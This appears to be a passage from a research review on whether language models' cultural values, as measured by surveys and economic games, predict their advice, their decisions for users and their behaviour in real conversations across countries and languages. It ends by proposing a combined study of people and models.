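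Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people expect of a language model that makes the decision in a dictator game. In September 2025, they asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every way of dividing £10, from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (1). Half the participants were told that the dictator was a person, and the rest that a person had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected split matched the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

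An equal split got the highest average rating in both groups. But people rated the model's decision lower than a person's identical decision for eight of the eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving 7 pounds. Even an equal split was rated 0.196 points lower when the model chose it, so people may partly disapprove of delegating the decision at all. Nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole 10 pounds was the best choice when a model was deciding as when a person was.

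A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, examined how people judge rejections in the ultimatum game. Participants did not think it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it. They found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but only if the offer was more than half the total.

People consider an equal split the most appropriate, but on average they give much less. GPT-4o's equal splits might therefore represent what people think is appropriate rather than what they do. If a model always gives half, a user who lets it divide money may end up giving more than they would have chosen to. Both samples came from rich English-speaking countries, so they don't show what people in Cairo or Dhaka would expect.

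### Better designs

A disguised game has the structure of a well-known one but a different story and different numbers. For example, seven households share a water pump, and each decides how many hours to spend repairing it. Every hour of work saves each household 20 minutes, so a household that works for an hour spends 60 minutes and gets 20 back, while the seven households together save 140. This is a public goods game, but a model is less likely to recognise it than one about tokens and a common pot. A model would be even less likely to recognise a newly invented game whose rules appear in no textbook.

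Disguising a game with a new story can change what the game means to the players. The Orma contributed to a public goods game as they would to a village collection, but they might associate a water pump with a different obligation. People from the population would therefore have to play the disguised version too. Collecting their data after the model's training has ended would also ensure that the model hasn't learned from the results. González Bonorino and colleagues similarly propose simulating a society where nobody has run the experiment and recording the predictions before doing the fieldwork.

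Other checks need no new participants. Researchers can multiply the payoffs by 0.1 and by 100 and see whether the model still resembles the same population. They can test whether the model's choices match people's over ten rounds, as Teo did, since an average can match by accident. They can resolve the ambiguity about roles by running each game in three versions, with the model playing for itself, for a user who expressed no wishes, and for a user who asked it to get as much as possible. If it gives half in all three, it is probably applying a fixed rule about fairness. If it gives half only when playing for itself, its choice is weak evidence of how it would handle a user's money.

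## Whether test results predict how a model behaves in use

People tend to assume that if a model answers a survey as Germans do, it will also advise and act as Germans would. Few studies have tested this directly, because a direct test requires people and models to do the same realistic tasks. Most studies test something narrower, such as whether the results of one survey carry over to another, or whether a model chooses actions that fit the values it has endorsed.

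### From one survey to another

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a country's scores on one survey gives that country's answers on another. For each of 16 countries, they took six national scores from the Global Preference Survey, including trust, risk-taking and altruism, and kept only whether each was above or below the world average. They used this to mark the preferred reply in 658 pairs of contrasting replies to everyday scenarios. For a country with above-average trust, for example, they marked the more trusting reply. For each country, they trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on most of the labelled pairs, then asked it 23 WVS questions without naming a country.

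They kept four questions apart:

- Did the models learn the labels? On pairs left out of the training, they favoured the labelled reply 82% of the time.
- Did the models' WVS answers rank the countries as the Global Preference Survey does? On trust they did so fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74.
- Do people's WVS answers rank the countries that way? On trust, the correlation was only 0.39.
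- Did the models' WVS answers rank the countries as people's WVS answers do? On trust, the correlation was 0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.77, so the data can't settle it.

Even a model that ranked the 16 countries exactly as the Global Preference Survey does would correlate at only 0.39 with people's World Values Survey answers, because that is how well the two surveys agree. The researchers also compared the two surveys across up to 42 countries, using only human data.

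| Trait in the Global Preference Survey | WVS questions used for comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reciprocity | Difficulty of choosing moral rules; whether theft, benefit fraud and the death penalty are justifiable | 0.42 |
| Trust | Trust in various groups; confidence in churches and parliament | 0.35 |
| Positive reciprocity | Confidence in charities | 0.05 |
| Altruism | Membership of environmental, charitable and self-help groups | 0.03 |
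| Risk-taking | Views on income equality, private ownership, competition and fare-dodging | −0.06 |

The WVS questions are weak substitutes, since someone can be generous without joining a charity. The low correlations for risk and altruism therefore don't mean that the surveys contradict each other, but they do show that a model's match with a country on the WVS is a poor predictor of how the model's altruism would compare with the country's.

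Changing the type of question can also change what a study concludes about a model. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with claims from Kialo, a debating website. The two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. This result and the earlier finding that Chinese models match Germany better than China on the WVS could both be true, because a Chinese model may be slightly closer to China than an American model is and still be closer to Germany than to China. Negru and colleagues also limited this comparison to statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are.

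### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists who ask people how much they would pay for something can check the answers against real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this check has no direct equivalent for a model, which has nothing at stake. Researchers instead usually compare a model's stated values with its choices between actions described in writing.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. For each combination, they asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values from Schwartz's theory. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers measured consistency with

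F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*),

where *b* is the number of values a model rejected in both tasks and *m* is the number of mismatches. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.18.

These scores make the models look less consistent than they were. The models agreed with most values, so *b* was small, which lowers F1 even when mismatches are rare. With 15 mismatches in 100 values, a model that rejects 20 values in both tasks scores 0.73, while one that rejects 3 scores 0.29. Mismatches ranged from 14% of cases for GPT-4o to 19% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

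Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Some of this difference could have the same cause if the model rejected fewer values when the prompt mentioned the Philippines.

Some mismatches may also come from how the actions were written. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, as most managers do. When people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked 90 of the actions, they accepted 88% as correct. An error rate of 12% could account for many of the mismatches.

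Neither people nor models consistently act on the values they state. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), both completed Schwartz's questionnaire and chose what to do in scenarios about topics such as work, money and relationships. Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models, so the questionnaire predicted choices poorly for both, and only slightly worse for models.

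Two other results seem to disagree with each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.874 between ten models' questionnaire ratings and the values that GPT-4o identified in their answers to open questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire items into practical scenarios and concluded that models' descriptions of themselves can't predict their behaviour.

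One likely reason is that these studies measured different things. An average of correlations within each model shows whether the questionnaire puts that model's values in the right order, but not whether it can tell models apart. Suppose model A scores 6, 4 and 1 for kindness, security and power on a questionnaire, but 5, 4 and 2 in its advice. Model B scores 5, 4 and 2 on the questionnaire and 6, 4 and 1 in its advice. The correlation within each model is above 0.99, yet the questionnaire scores point to the wrong model as the one giving kinder advice. Cultural comparisons depend on such differences in degree, because nearly every population and every model puts kindness above power.

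### Advice

In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) prepared 50 dilemmas for each of five of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. In one, a medicine protects the user's vulnerable family but makes the user very ill. Taking it is the collectivist choice, and refusing it is the individualist one. The prompt told the model to choose a side. To represent each of 36 countries, the researchers either told the model to imagine it was "proudly and thoroughly" from that country or translated the dilemma into a language closely tied to it. They then correlated the models' choices with the countries' published scores on those dimensions.

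| Model | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.46 / −0.13 | 0.38 / 0.04 | −0.11 / −0.39 |
| Gemma | 0.32 / 0.05 | 0.03 / −0.04 | −0.24 / −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.39 / −0.35 | −0.49 / 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.27 / −0.13 | −0.11 / −0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 / 0.05 | 0.35 / −0.14 | 0.14 / −0.40 |

Only 12 of the study's 50 correlations were statistically significant, and four of those were negative. With 36 countries, a correlation must be above about 0.33 or below −0.33 to be significant. On power distance, most models tended to advise less deference in countries whose people accept hierarchy more. A model that gives more individualist advice for more individualist countries may therefore still get other dimensions wrong. The models are old, and using an imagined nationality tests steerability more than the advice an ordinary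 user would get.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer models without assigning them a nationality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. In some versions the user named their country, as in "I am from India". Two other models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the replies scored 0.76 points higher than the user's country did on related WVS questions. They scored 1.85 points higher for Nigeria and 0.43 points lower for Japan.

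The gaps are hard to interpret because the study used the wrong survey questions. It measured deference to authority with WVS question 71, which is about confidence in the government, and attitudes to divorce with question 45, which is about whether greater respect for authority would be good. The scaling is also doubtful, because Japan got the maximum score of 5 on religion, which on the scale described would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the least religious answer.

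The ratings of the advice don't depend on those questions. They averaged about 4, which suggests that the models leaned towards individualist advice. However, the ratings came from two other models, and the two sets correlated at only 0.575. Writing in the user's own language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found a similar tendency in everyday dilemmas, where models consistently put exploration and growth ahead of kindness and connection, but it didn't compare countries. Pourdavood's test is still the closest match between survey and advice, since it turned each WVS question into a request for advice on the same subject.

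### Decisions for a user

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had five models decide whether a user should accept money for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The study varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and the payment, from 1 to 25 dollars. It used the answers to estimate the lowest payment each model would accept.

All five models required the largest amounts, on average, for users in Europe. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted about $1.10 for users in Africa and $6.30 for users in Europe. Its amounts rose with average income, which explained 84% of the variation between countries. National patience scores from surveys of people explained 28% of the variation for GLM-5.2 and no more than 30% for any of the models.

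A model may have learned what an hour of work earns in a country rather than how its people feel about waiting. Income is a plausible guide, but it could lead a model to accept a poor deal for a well-paid lawyer in Lagos. The patience scores are also an imperfect comparison, because they measure willingness to wait for a larger reward rather than the cost of a delay. Some models were also very sensitive to wording. With one version of the prompt, Mistral Large 3 required the maximum of 25 dollars for every country.

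### The text a model is writing

Most surveys give a model only a question, whereas users often ask for a particular kind of text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices to test whether the kind of text affects a model's choices. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral version, they got only the question.

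In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between types of text, 10% between paraphrases and 5% between temperatures. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance threshold used, which was also 5%. Claude was the most sensitive to the type of text, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons.

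All five models favoured poorer countries more than usual in the video script and richer countries more than usual in the neutral version. A survey without any context may therefore produce answers from one end of a model's range.

The second experiment repeated the method that Mazeika and colleagues used to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. The broad order of 50 outcomes was very stable across types of text, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but exact trade-offs were not. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five versions was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure exaggerates the usual change, because the gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates partly reflects noise. The typical difference between any two versions was a factor of 1.55.

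People also express themselves differently in a school essay and a video. The models may have been guessing what a video blogger would say, and the researchers don't try to separate this from a change in the models' own preferences. Readers see the same text either way. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a model that resembles Germans on a survey would resemble another population in a video script.

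### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, examined the values that the company's models express to users. It started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, the study used Claude models to read the conversations. The models selected the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on facts, and labelled each reply with any considerations that seemed to guide it. Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

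The resulting list of 3,307 values was very unlike the contents of a values survey. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the total. "Filial piety" was one of the rare ones, even though countries differ on family duty. A model's survey profile may therefore be relevant to only a small share of what people ask it, though that is still a large number when there are millions of conversations.

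The values Claude expressed also depended on the task and the user. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice. Claude expressed one of the user's values in about 20% of the conversations where it supported those values, compared with 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. A survey that asks each question in isolation can't detect this kind of response to the user.

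In July 2026, Anthropic extended the method to 309,815 conversations with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages, roughly 5,000 for each combination of language and model. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones, and Claude marked each as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for values that tend to occur together, as researchers do with survey answers to build the cultural map, and found four axes.

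| Axis | Languages with the clearest leanings |
|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (guarding against harm) | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigor | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor (admitting uncertainty) or execution (giving a polished answer) | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

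Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore form different opinions of how good it is.

The four axes captured 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes this as 15% of the *remaining* variation, presumably what was left after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated, four axes would capture only a little over 1%, so the patterns are real, but they leave out most of the variation. The differences between models were also small compared with those between conversations. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart on deference and caution. If positions on that axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

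Hindi speakers may ask for different things than Russian speakers, so the researchers controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. This makes the languages easier to compare, but controlling for users' values may also hide some cultural adaptation. If Arabic speakers mention religious duty more often and Claude responds to it, the control removes at least part of that response from the comparison, even though a user in Cairo might think a culturally suitable adviser should respond that way.

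The study can't show whether Claude in Hindi is closer to the values of Hindi speakers, because it has no human advice to compare with Claude's. A Hindi-speaking friend might be warmer than Claude, or much blunter. The study's axes also don't correspond to those of the cultural map, so a researcher can't look up India's position on them.

Using Claude as the labeller adds another uncertainty. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Hindi replies will look warmer even when Hindi speakers would find them neutral. An overall accuracy figure doesn't rule out this problem of measurement invariance. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what causes the differences between languages, or which of them users want.

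### A study with people and models

| Method | Realism | Control | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire | Low, since users seldom ask for a rating from 1 to 10 | High | Around 100 countries |
| Economic game | Low for models, which have no money at stake | High | Many societies, often with small samples |
| Choice between written actions | Fairly low, since users rarely offer two fixed options | High | Little |
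| Advice on invented cases | Fairly high | High | Very little, so researchers use survey averages |
| Real conversations | Highest | Low, since users decide what to ask | None |

Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters, another realistic task without human ratings for comparison. Economic games do have human results, but Levitt and List doubt that those results predict how people behave outside the laboratory.

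*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) comes closer to what is needed. People and six models completed the same 30 everyday tasks, but only in English and in an American context. A cross-cultural version could ask people and models for advice on real dilemmas. Researchers would collect 40 dilemmas from four countries, remove personal details and have local people check that each one makes sense in their country. In every country, 30 people would write advice on each dilemma, for a total of 4,800 pieces of advice, which 480 people could write at ten each. Models would advise on the same dilemmas in the local language, without being assigned a persona.

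Local raters, not knowing who wrote each piece of advice, would then judge what it recommends, how firmly, and whether it would be acceptable where they live. Models often have a recognisable style, so editors would first have to make the advice similar in length and tone. Several raters should read each piece, since people in one country will disagree. To set a standard for the models, researchers would score each human adviser against the others.

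The same people and models would also complete the WVS. Researchers could then calculate how far each model is from each country on the survey and in its advice, and check whether the two distances are correlated. They could also test how well people's survey answers predict the advice they give. If the link is weak for people too, the survey is a poor guide to advice in general, not just models' advice.
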